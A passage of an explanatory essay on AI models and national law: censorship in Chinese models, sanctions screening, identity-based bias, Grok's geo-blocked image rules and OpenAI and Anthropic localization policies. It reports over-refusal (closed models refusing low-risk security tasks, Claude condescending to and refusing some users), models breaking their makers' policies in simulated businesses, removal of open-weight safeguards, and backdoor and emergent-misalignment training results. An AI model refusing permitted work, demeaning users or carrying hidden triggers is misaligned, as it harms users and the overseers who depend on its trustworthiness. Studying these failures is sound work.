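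Other people can train the restriction out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes independent groups that altered R1 so that it answers political questions and keeps most of its other abilities. In July the American company CTGT distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both on 152 pairs of prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model did not inherit the censorship. DeepSeek's model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's described evidence of "internment-type facilities". The study covered only one pair of models, and CTGT sells distilled models to businesses, though not ones based on Chinese models.

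Colville and colleagues are less optimistic. They tested models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of official guidance. Versions of DeepSeek advertised by their developers as uncensored still followed the official framing. These findings are compatible with CTGT's, because a refusal is much easier to find and remove than a slant. A developer can count refusals automatically, but has to know the subject to notice that an answer on religion in China leaves something out. The China Media Project's tests were qualitative, so they don't show how often this happens.

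The same weakness affects restrictions that almost everyone supports. In an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, the US standards institute NIST (2026) noted that people who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist hostile prompts well. A government can therefore use refusals trained into open weights to influence careless users in any country, but not to stop determined users, even within its own borders.

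### The authorities' case and the critics'

The 2025 standard presents its rules as a response to new security risks. According to its introduction, generative AI has spread quickly and urgently needs a safety baseline, above all in services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Much of the standard would be uncontroversial in other countries, including its rules on privacy, protection of minors and discrimination. Chinese officials can also cite the second question bank as evidence that they want models to discuss the country's history and politics.

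Critics object mainly to the political restrictions. A ban on "harming the national image" can cover an accurate account of a massacre. Pan and Xu argue that the restrictions most harm people who know little about a subject, because they are asking in order to learn and may not recognise a false or incomplete answer. An informed user who asks about Tiananmen Square to test the model is barely harmed.

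Colville and colleagues, whose work the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded, see an attempt to influence foreigners as well. They quote Chinese officials and scholars who describe AI as a way to spread favourable stories about China and increase the country's influence over international debate. These quotations are good evidence of what some officials hope for, but they don't show that DeepSeek or Qwen has changed many minds abroad. Showing that would require studies of users as well as of the models' answers.

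Liu and colleagues raise an objection that Chinese officials might take more seriously. Earlier research found that China's censors often left criticism online and focused on posts that could mobilize people, partly because leaders learn about corrupt officials and failing policies from complaints. A model that refuses to help a citizen write a complaint about the local government also keeps that information from the central government.

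## Sanctions questions put to the model: refusing the request or the person

China's content rules suit enforcement by the model because they concern what the user asks for. Sanctions mostly concern who is involved, and the model has little evidence of that. It can read what users write about themselves, but it can't verify a name, an address or a company's owners unless someone gives it the records. It can still help enforce sanctions because people often describe what they are about to do, and the description may show that a sale is illegal even when the seller is eligible to use the model.

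### What the usage policies say

The current usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention sanctions. Anthropic's comes closest in its section on weapons, which forbids users to "circumvent regulatory controls (including licensing or export controls)" to acquire or transfer weapons. Evading sanctions on ordinary goods would fall under a general ban on violating "applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", and a false customs form could fall under the ban on falsified documents. OpenAI prohibits "illicit activities, goods, or services", weapons procurement, deceit and fraud, but doesn't explain what counts as illicit.

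Anthropic's reference to the user's jurisdiction matters because countries disagree about sanctions. Nayara Energy is on the EU's sanctions list, so a clerk in Hamburg who prepares an invoice for the company could commit an offence, while a clerk in Mumbai who does the same may be breaking no Indian law. To apply the policy, the model would need to know which clerk it was helping, and it could often rely only on what the clerk told it.

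The policies also set rules for customers, without promising how the model will behave. In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), the Aithos Foundation, a group that studies AI decision-making, compared models' behavior with their makers' policies. It ran models as agents in simulated European businesses and gave them instructions they could follow only by breaking EU privacy or AI law. According to AI judges, the models did things that their makers' policies forbid in 2 percent (Claude Opus 4.8) to 79 percent (Grok 4.3) of runs. In another test, the researchers named the jurisdiction, told the models to obey the law, and supplied the text of the statutes with worked examples of breaches. Average legal compliance rose only from 31 to 44 percent.

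A reader objected that these agents had contradictory orders, one to obey the law and one to do something illegal. That is fair, and it limits how far the results apply to agents that nobody is pushing to break the law. But the same conflict could easily arise at a freight company where the compliance department writes the system prompt and a clerk wants the goods shipped.

### A machine tool with a second buyer

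In an invented example, a freight clerk in Rotterdam asks a model to prepare the export papers for a container. The container will carry a milling machine, which a Dutch manufacturer has sold to a dealer in Istanbul, and goods for eleven other customers. The model writes the invoices and packing lists and works out the customs codes. Before it drafts the end-user statement, which declares who will use the machine, the clerk mentions a second address for the crate's label. The dealer will send the machine on to an engineering company on the EU's sanctions list.

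API gating would not detect a problem, because the account details are accurate and raise no concerns. The clerk connects from the Netherlands, the employer is a Dutch company with no blocked owners, and the account's bills have been paid for years. The barred party is the engineering company that will receive the machine. It never uses the AI company's service, so no check on the model's users could catch the problem.

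Another system outside the model might catch it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models among the automated tools that look for violations, alongside human review. One of these tools could flag the engineering company's name. But a simple blocklist would also flag the name if the clerk had written that his firm refuses to sell to that company. Blocking the request would hold up the papers for the eleven other customers.

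The model has the whole conversation, so it can be more precise. An end-user statement that named the dealer would be false, and one that named the engineering company would record a sale that is illegal without a licence or an exemption. The model can decline to write the statement, explain why, and ask whether the firm has a licence. It should also advise the clerk to hold back the machine's finished invoice and packing list until the compliance department has reviewed the sale. It can then complete the papers for the other eleven customers, whose goods are unrelated to the problem. If the model is working as an agent in the firm's customs software, it should leave the machine's declaration as an unsent draft with a note attached, because a colleague might otherwise assume it was ready and submit it.

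This only works because the clerk mentioned the second buyer. People who know that a sale is illegal have little reason to say so, and the model would probably miss most of them. Refusing to help them also achieves little, since anyone in the trade can fill in an end-user statement without AI. Clerks who did not realise that a resale mattered benefit most, because they find out before the ship leaves.

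The model also has to recognise the buyer. The EU listed Nayara in July 2025, so a model whose training data ended that June would treat it as an ordinary refinery. Giving the model a current copy of the list would solve this, but the list would not show that blocked persons own an unlisted company. The model could add up the shareholdings if the clerk supplied them.

### Sanctioned news outlets

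Chatbots have supplied sanctioned content even when the request named the sanctioned party. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, asked six chatbots for news from these and other sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised the articles, with links and quotations, and did not consistently mention the sanctions, according to The Insider, an independent Russian news site. Google's Gemini and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that chatbots sometimes produced the summaries after opening web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

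RSF argues that Meta AI's refusals show compliance is technically possible, and has asked the EU to act against the other companies. But such refusals keep RT's version of the war from researchers who study propaganda as well as from ordinary readers. A summary that identified RT as sanctioned would have served both groups better, though it might not satisfy European regulators.

Intermediaries make sanctioned parties harder to recognise. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, questioned four chatbots in five languages about the war. Its *Talking Points* (2025) reports that almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. According to The Insider, ChatGPT cited an RT article in three languages that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted. The reprint hid the article's origin, much as the dealer in Istanbul would have hidden the machine's final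 buyer if the clerk had not mentioned the label.

### Lawful users with suspicious questions

Some lawful requests look worse than the clerk's, and a model that reacted to the subject alone would refuse them all. A compliance officer asks how exporters disguise the final buyer of a machine, because she trains staff to spot it. A journalist has shipping records and wants to work out how a Dutch machine reached a sanctioned factory. An aid worker with a government licence needs papers for water pumps going to North Korea.

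A model can do better by considering what its help would accomplish. The officer and the journalist want an explanation and are not preparing a shipment, so the model can describe the warning signs of a disguised sale without planning one. The aid worker is preparing a shipment, and the model can't verify the licence. But export paperwork normally has a place for a licence number, so the model can ask for the number, enter it, and remind the aid worker to confirm that the licence covers pumps. Someone without a licence would then have to give officials a false number, which they could detect.

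Models are likely to judge acts better than identities, mainly because the conversation usually describes at least part of the act, and the model can ask about whatever is missing. A person's identity is only a claim, which the model can't confirm by asking more questions.

Models do not yet make such distinctions reliably. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Excluding cases that required dangerous knowledge, they helped 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent when the rule was sound. The rule's flaws clearly affected their answers, but in most cases they still didn't help. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped in 64.3 percent of the cases with bad rules and Claude Opus 4.6 in 50.2 percent. The licensed aid worker has a stronger claim than any of these users, since someone with a licence has no rule to evade,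 but a cautious model might overlook the difference.

Caution can lead models to refuse even lower-risk cybersecurity requests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on tasks useful to both attackers and defenders. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for code that demonstrates or exploits a flaw, including 157 requests that the benchmark rated as lower-risk. The three open-weight models refused a total of 15 requests. Defenders and criminals refused by the closed models can therefore switch to an open one.

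Anthropic lets some of these defenders apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and has a similar programme for the life sciences. Its usage policy includes no equivalent for sanctions lawyers, investigators or aid organisations. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. These exceptions are more likely to help a large charity than a freelance journalist.

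### The biography experiment of 2024

A developer could also tell the model to consider the user's identity. Users often mention where they come from, and some products remember it between conversations. An experiment on early-2024 models suggests that this information can affect answers unrelated to any restriction.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 testing common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They compared the answers of GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B with the same models' answers without a biography.

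On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. The drop was largest for users who were both. Country made less difference on its own. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were about equally accurate for Americans, Iranians and Chinese, but Claude was significantly less accurate for Iranians on both sets of questions. Claude was more accurate for the Chinese users than with no biography at all, so a country's rivalry with the United States does not by itself explain the lower accuracy for Iranians.

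The refusals were more striking, and almost all of the difference came from Claude.

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users, some of it in imitation broken English. Claude also declined to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain topics, including nuclear power, weapons, drugs, anatomy, women's health and the September 11 attacks. These were quiz questions with the correct answer listed among the options, and no embargo covers anatomy, though a sanctions officer might see some sense in being careful about nuclear questions from Iran.

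The design somewhat exaggerates the problem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated were stereotyped and that people rarely introduce themselves this way before asking a question. The 11 percent figure also combines poor education with foreign origin, so it does not measure the effect of nationality alone.

### Nationality and later models

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects, though none repeated the same test. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, for example by winning a licence that a competitor holds. The system prompt gave the user's country. Swapping the user and the other party between the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Even so, the models refused users from China or its allies more often on every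 kind of request, including control requests that shifted nobody's power. American and Chinese models showed the same pattern, so the developer's nationality does not explain it. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, which could have changed the results in either direction.

A user's nationality can also change an answer unpredictably. *Poli-Bias* (2026) found that, on questions about international conflicts, between 12 and 33 percent of paired answers moved towards the user's country, depending on the model, while 7 to 23 percent moved away from it. Names alone can have an effect too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) varied the names in logic puzzles and found that the largest gap for any nationality was at most 4.7 points in 23 of 29 models. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 was the clear exception, refusing 46 percent of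 puzzles with Indian names and 87 percent of those with Japanese names, although it was about equally accurate on the puzzles it answered.

The best argument for letting a model act on a user's identity is that the model sometimes has evidence that access controls lack. A user who writes "I live in Tehran" has revealed more than a network address could. But that sentence shows where the user lives, not their nationality, and hardly any of the rules depend on nationality. The US order of June 2026 did, but it exempted foreigners with green cards, whom a model could not have identified.

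A model that acted on such remarks would also penalise users for being open. Barred users would soon learn not to mention their country. An Iranian doctor in Toronto would have no reason to hide that she trained in Shiraz, and she could be refused an answer after mentioning it to help the model answer at the right level.

The 2024 experiment supports a further objection, that a model given information about a user's identity for one rule will also let it affect other answers. Nobody had told Claude to enforce anything, yet a biography changed its answers about anatomy. This does not prove that a carefully worded instruction would have the same side effect. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, which suggests that details about a customer can also damage work that a model agrees to do. A company that wants to use a remark about residence could send it to the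 staff who review accounts, who can ask the user for proof while the model continues to answer normally.

### Screening names for banks

Language models are much better at judging identity when they have records to compare. Banks have to check customers and payments against sanctions lists, usually with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the US Federal Reserve Board tested whether language models could do this better.

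The researchers took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each one with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a close variant that still matched and one that did not. For example, "Havin Bank Limited" matches "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co." GPT-4o proposed the close variants and the researchers reviewed them. Eight other models, one larger and one smaller from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, then scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

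Compared with the best fuzzy method, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives and found 11 percent more of the true matches. The smaller models found just as many matches and cut false positives by 80 percent. If a bank's software raised 1,000 false alerts a day and the same reduction held, the larger models would raise about 80.

The drawback was that the larger models were slow, taking about 180 seconds on average for 400 comparisons, while fuzzy matching took seven milliseconds. At those rates, comparing one customer with 10,000 listed names would take a language model 75 minutes and fuzzy matching less than a fifth of a second. Allen and Hatfield therefore relied on fuzzy matching alone for pairs it scored below 45 or above 98 and sent only the rest to a model. This cut the running time by 45 percent without losing accuracy. A bank would probably save far more time,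 because most names on a sanctions list look nothing like the customer's.

A bank's real work is harder than this test. All the entries came from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, whereas the languages most common on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The study also left out personal names, and the variants that counted as innocent were fixed in advance. A sanctioned bank might start trading as "Haven Banking Co.", and a model that confidently treated this as a different bank would let it through.

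*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested the screening of personal names, using 12,200 fictional customers based partly on people on the British and EU sanctions lists. Three open models reviewed the 7,383 alerts raised by ordinary screening. They passed between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to a second reviewer, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule based on dates of birth. But fuzzy matching had found only 69 percent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names, and a more advanced method found 74 percent, so about a quarter of those listed people never reached the models. The study supports using the models only after a fixed date-of-birth check, with a second review for every doubtful name.

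Names in different scripts also cause mistakes in the model's own judgement. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) found that language models scored 98 to 99 percent on a public benchmark of 756,000 pairs of records, while a rule-based system scored 91.3 percent. The rule-based system tended to match too many records, and the language models made mistakes on names transliterated from one script to another.

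Unlike a model refusing a user in conversation, a screening model receives both records and one narrow question from the bank, and returns a score without speaking to the customer. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) compares identification to friends working out which Stephen someone means from the school he went to or the person he used to date. A compliance database can hold that kind of background, but a chatbot usually has only what the user chooses to tell it.

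An AI company could use a model in the same way when a business opens an account, to compare the business's registration documents and shareholders with the sanctions lists. A clerk at a wrongly flagged company would have to wait for a person to review the match, but the wait would come before anyone was halfway through the paperwork for a container.

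## ChatGPT and Grok: one model under many countries' laws

A clerk in Hamburg and a clerk in Mumbai need different answers about an invoice for Nayara Energy because they are bound by different sanctions. In early 2026, two companies announced that their products' output would also depend on the user's country. X, Elon Musk's social network, blocked the chatbot Grok from producing certain images where they were illegal. OpenAI explained how it would adapt ChatGPT to individual countries and their laws. Neither policy closes anyone's account, but the worry is that people in different countries may no longer be using the same model.

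### Grok's country block

Musk's company xAI makes Grok and offers it inside X and as a separate chatbot. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. More than half showed people in underwear or bikinis, and 2 percent, or about 400, depicted children, according to *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*, a post by NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation.

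X first limited its image-alteration features to paying users, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts. This reduced the number of people who could alter images but didn't restrict what they could make. Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok altogether, and California announced an investigation, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

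On January 14, X announced two broader rules, which DW quotes. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. X would also stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Musk wrote that Grok itself would refuse to produce anything illegal, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The announcement didn't explain how the geographic block and the model's refusals would work together.

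Applying the editing rule requires only the picture and the request. Applying the generation rule also requires the user's location and a judgement about each country's law, and X named no countries in its announcement. Laws on intimate images can depend on whether the person in the picture consented or whether the user shares the result, and an all-or-nothing country-wide block can't account for either.

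The user's location can also be the wrong one to check. Suppose a man in a country that permits these images asks for one of a former colleague, who lives in a country that bans them. The block allows the request because he is in a permitted place. If he posts the picture on X, the colleague's neighbours may see it. Checking the reader's location makes sense for a content law that protects readers, but the person harmed by a fake image may live anywhere. The worldwide editing rule avoids this problem, though it also stops a swimwear shop from editing a photograph of a model who has agreed to it.

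Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok after the announcement. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and told Grok that the person shown did not consent. In mid-January Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent), and later that month for 29 of 43 (67 percent). With so few prompts, the drop could easily be chance. NCOSE also concluded that Grok was still undressing women in images.

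In these failures, the reporters were asking the Grok chatbot to edit photographs. X had said it was stopping such edits everywhere, but it had announced that rule for Grok's account on the social network, so people could still get the pictures from the same model through the chatbot. The failures therefore don't show that X's location checks were inaccurate. Testing the country block would require sending the same generation request from a place where the image was legal and from a place where it was not.

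Malaysia restored access to Grok later in January, and Indonesia followed at the start of February. Elsewhere, the dispute moved to regulators. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26 into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features to its network.

### What OpenAI lets a national ChatGPT change

OpenAI published its policy before most of the national versions existed. In February, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explained that few countries can build leading models themselves and that many governments want to adapt an existing one. OpenAI was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that used local curricula and teaching methods. Three days later, eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version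 adapted to the Emirates' dialect, culture and law. Besides adapting content as the Estonian version does, the Emirati version might leave some information out of its answers.

OpenAI promised that localization could change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds to comply with the law.

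Suppose a country bans criticism of its king. A student there asks for the five main causes of a constitutional crisis, one of which was the king's conduct. Under OpenAI's policy, the local ChatGPT would give four causes and add that it had left out material critical of the monarchy because local law prohibits it. The answer is incomplete, but the student knows roughly what to look for elsewhere. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, gave stock answers on Chinese politics that looked complete.

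If the student asks ChatGPT to write the essay as a separate file, the notice may stay in the chat, and a teacher who reads the essay would see only four causes. OpenAI could prevent this by putting the notice in the file as well. It would be harder to comply with a law that also forbids telling users about the omission. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise or stop offering that version. OpenAI did not explain in its February policy which it would choose.

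The October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, includes a section on local law (OpenAI, 2025). It requires models to obey applicable law, including the law of the place where OpenAI deploys them, but only in ways consistent with its "red-line principles". These principles rule out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI would therefore have a basis for refusing to comply with some laws, such as one that required ChatGPT to identify dissidents.

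In February, OpenAI promised that localization "will not override the binding rules" in the Spec, including the rule on objectivity. That sounds firmer than the Spec itself, which makes an exception for localization that "relates to legal compliance". Without that exception, OpenAI could hardly omit one of the student's five causes, because the omission changes the substance of the answer.

Another limit is that OpenAI's strongest promises about transparency and localization apply to its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages developers who use its API to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. The rule about disclosing omissions made for legal reasons does bind developers, because the Spec puts it at the "system" level, which only OpenAI can override. OpenAI could override it with a message that users, and sometimes developers, never see. In March, OpenAI's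 *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) added a commitment never to use such messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. That commitment wouldn't cover a chatbot that a ministry built on OpenAI's models.

### What the two companies want to keep constant

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. It published the current version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version's five central values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found the red-line principles unchanged, so the commitments on localization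 and transparency remain. Mowshowitz considers it a change for the worse that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law when it explains its highest-ranking rules.

The new version has a section on context, which matters for users whose country a model has been given or infers. GPT shouldn't use a fact about a user just because it is available, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the update, adds that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. If they ask how GPT used their context, it should answer fully and accurately. A user in Tehran who got an incomplete answer about anatomy could ask whether his location had affected it, but he would first have to suspect this.

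Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on specific rules. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional who takes the law seriously. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may restrict what it does if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, but they may not turn it against its users or have it illegally discriminate against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere, though it need not explain why. It also shouldn't give a deliberately weakened answer and present it as its best work.

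OpenAI's rule is stricter for the student asking about the king, because ChatGPT must state both the type of information it left out and the legal reason, while Claude could decline part of the question without mentioning the law. Anthropic asks for more consistency of character. Claude may adapt its tone to the setting, but its underlying values and personality should stay the same. OpenAI dropped most of its style rules in October, and Mowshowitz regrets that instructions to love humanity and be curious went with them. Under the new Spec, GPT could have quite different manners in two countries, provided it gave the same facts and was equally honest in both.

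Both companies are describing goals. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Models ignored their makers' policies in simulated European businesses, which is a reason to take that admission seriously.

### Can one character obey different laws?

On this view, a model can leave things out in one country and include them in another without any change in character. Its conduct differs for a reason that an honest person could give. A doctor who moves from Dublin to Dubai similarly stops offering some treatments because the law there forbids them, but she keeps her skill and her concern for her patients.

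One objection is that the doctor treats her patients in one place at a time, while a model serves both countries at once. Two students can send it the same question in the same minute and get unequal answers because of where they live or which passport they hold. Another objection is that the doctor deceives a patient if she tells him no treatment exists when she means that the treatment is illegal there, and obeying the law does not excuse the deception.

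A tenant in Lisbon and a tenant in Dublin who ask how to recover a deposit should hear about different laws, since the same answer would be wrong for one of them. This kind of variation does not treat them unequally. The practical danger is that the model guesses the wrong country, for instance by assuming that a question in Portuguese comes from Portugal when the tenant lives in Dublin. The model can avoid most of the harm by naming the country whose law it is describing, or by asking where the tenant lives.

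Differences in which outputs the model allows are harder to defend. The student who can't read about the king's conduct did not choose the law, and a reader abroad gets the full answer. Most of the blame belongs to the government that made the law. If OpenAI refused to comply and withdrew, the student might lose help with mathematics and medicine as well as history, which is a reasonable argument for a narrow restriction with a clear notice. The argument weakens as the law removes more, because a popular chatbot that omits a government's failings is valuable to that government. A doctor of steady character would also disobey some laws, such as an order to report patients for their politics, and OpenAI's red lines are meant to set a similar limit.

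It also matters whether the restriction follows the user's location or nationality. Countries generally apply content laws within their own borders, so a model that applied the king's law to everyone with that country's passport would extend censorship to people who had emigrated, perhaps partly to escape it. The analogy with the travelling doctor doesn't support restricting by nationality, because she follows the rules of the place where she works, whatever passports her patients hold.

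The quality of permitted help should be the same in every country. A law against criticizing a monarch doesn't require a model to explain diabetes less well, and a doctor who took less care with foreign patients would have a defect of character. Yet the 2024 biography experiment found Claude less accurate for users described as Iranian, though it had not been told to treat them differently. Users can't easily detect this because each sees only one answer, so the company has to look for it by sending the same questions with different locations and comparing the results.

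The model should also be equally open in every country about leaving something out. The defence of different conduct depends on this honesty, and the objection about deception fails if the model admits the omission. A law might prevent it from giving the reason, but it can still truthfully say "I can't discuss this here", which lets the student know to look elsewhere. Presenting four causes as the complete list would be dishonest. If the law requires that, a company that cares about consistent character should withdraw the feature or the service.

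People on both sides of the dispute can agree on these two kinds of variation. They still disagree about lawful restrictions on output, and a company can answer that question only by deciding which laws it is willing to obey. It can't leave that decision to the model by telling it to obey every country's law, as Musk's principle for Grok seems to do, because some of those laws would require the model to harm its users.

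### Does a conditional rule stay conditional?

Even a defensible local rule could have side effects if a company trained the model to follow it. The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to requests for coding help with code that had security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not mention them.

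The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, including some that proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code when the user's message contained a particular marker and secure code otherwise. The bad behavior still spread beyond code, but it appeared almost only when the marker was present.

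| Training | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---:|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Insecure code | 20% |
| The same code, requested for a legitimate purpose such as a security class | about 0% |
| Insecure code only with the marker, tested without it | under 0.1% |
| Insecure code only with the marker, tested with it | about 50% |

Suppose a company trains a model to behave differently for users in one country, and the training has a similar effect. If the model gives misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time elsewhere, a tester there who asks 100 questions has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one. If the rate is 50 percent when a tester supplies the signal for that country, the chance of asking ten questions and seeing no misaligned answers is about one in a thousand. A company that localizes a model by training therefore has to test it under the conditions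 of every country it serves, on subjects that the local law doesn't mention.

In a later experiment, described in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name Israeli dishes when a prompt gave a date in 2027 and other countries' dishes when the date was earlier. The 2027 trigger also made its answers to political questions more centred on Israel, although the training had been about food. Training a model on a condition that looks harmless can evidently also affect whose side it takes more broadly.

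This is indirect evidence about localized chatbots. The insecure code harmed users who had asked for honest help, whereas a model that leaves out one cause of a crisis and says so is open about the omission. The security-class result suggests this difference matters a lot, because nearly identical code had no broad effect when the user had a good reason to want it. The model may learn more about what sort of assistant would write the code than about how to write it. If so, training a model to omit material secretly is riskier than training it to omit the same material with a notice.

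The closer evidence comes from the small model trained on censored answers about Taiwan, which began to censor other subjects too. But its censorship wasn't tied to a trigger such as the user's country, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rule for users in one country would spread to users in another. CrowdStrike's findings about R1's code for Tibet could also reflect this kind of spread, but they have other possible causes. None of these experiments taught a model to follow a country's law openly and then measured what else had changed. A company could run that test fairly cheaply by training one copy with notices and another without, then comparing both with the original on unrelated questions.

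A laboratory trigger is a marker that is either in the prompt or not, but a model trained on conversations from a real country would probably also learn from the language users write in and the names and cities they mention. It might then apply the king's law to a student in Toronto who writes in the language of the country her parents left. A location database would not make that mistake, because her connection is Canadian.

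### The same law as training, instruction or filter

Suppose the company trains the model to follow the ban on criticising the king. The model then follows the rule without further instruction, and the student will find it difficult to argue the model out of it. But if parliament repeals the ban on Monday, the company has to retrain or replace the model, and may not know whether it has undone all the effects of the original training. The model may also learn to avoid the subject without learning that a law is the reason, in which case it can't give the notice that OpenAI requires.

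If the company puts the rule in a system prompt, it can delete the rule on the day of the repeal. The model can use the wording to explain the omission, much as Claude Opus 5 could explain the suspension of Fable 5 from a notice in its prompt. The company can also supply the country from the account or connection, so the model doesn't have to guess it from the student's language. The company can train the model in one general habit for every country, which is to follow a stated local restriction narrowly and tell the user about it, and change only the restriction. This seems the best way to reconcile local law with a stable character.

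However, a persistent user may talk the model out of an instruction in its prompt, and information about a user's country can affect answers on other subjects, as the biographies did. A prompt should therefore state the restriction rather than describe the user in general terms. For example, "Omit criticism of the monarchy and say that local law requires this" gives the model less to misapply than a paragraph about the student's nationality, religion and region.

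An outside filter doesn't change the model, so a rule for one country can't affect the model's answers elsewhere. It suits Grok's images fairly well, because a filter can check the finished picture and release or block it. Text is harder to filter, because the king's conduct may appear in half a sentence of an otherwise lawful answer, and a filter that matches only his name might delete the whole history lesson. If a filter removes the fifth cause without notifying the model, the model's next reply may also refer to a paragraph the student never saw. The company can fix this by having the filter notify both the model and the student of what it removed.
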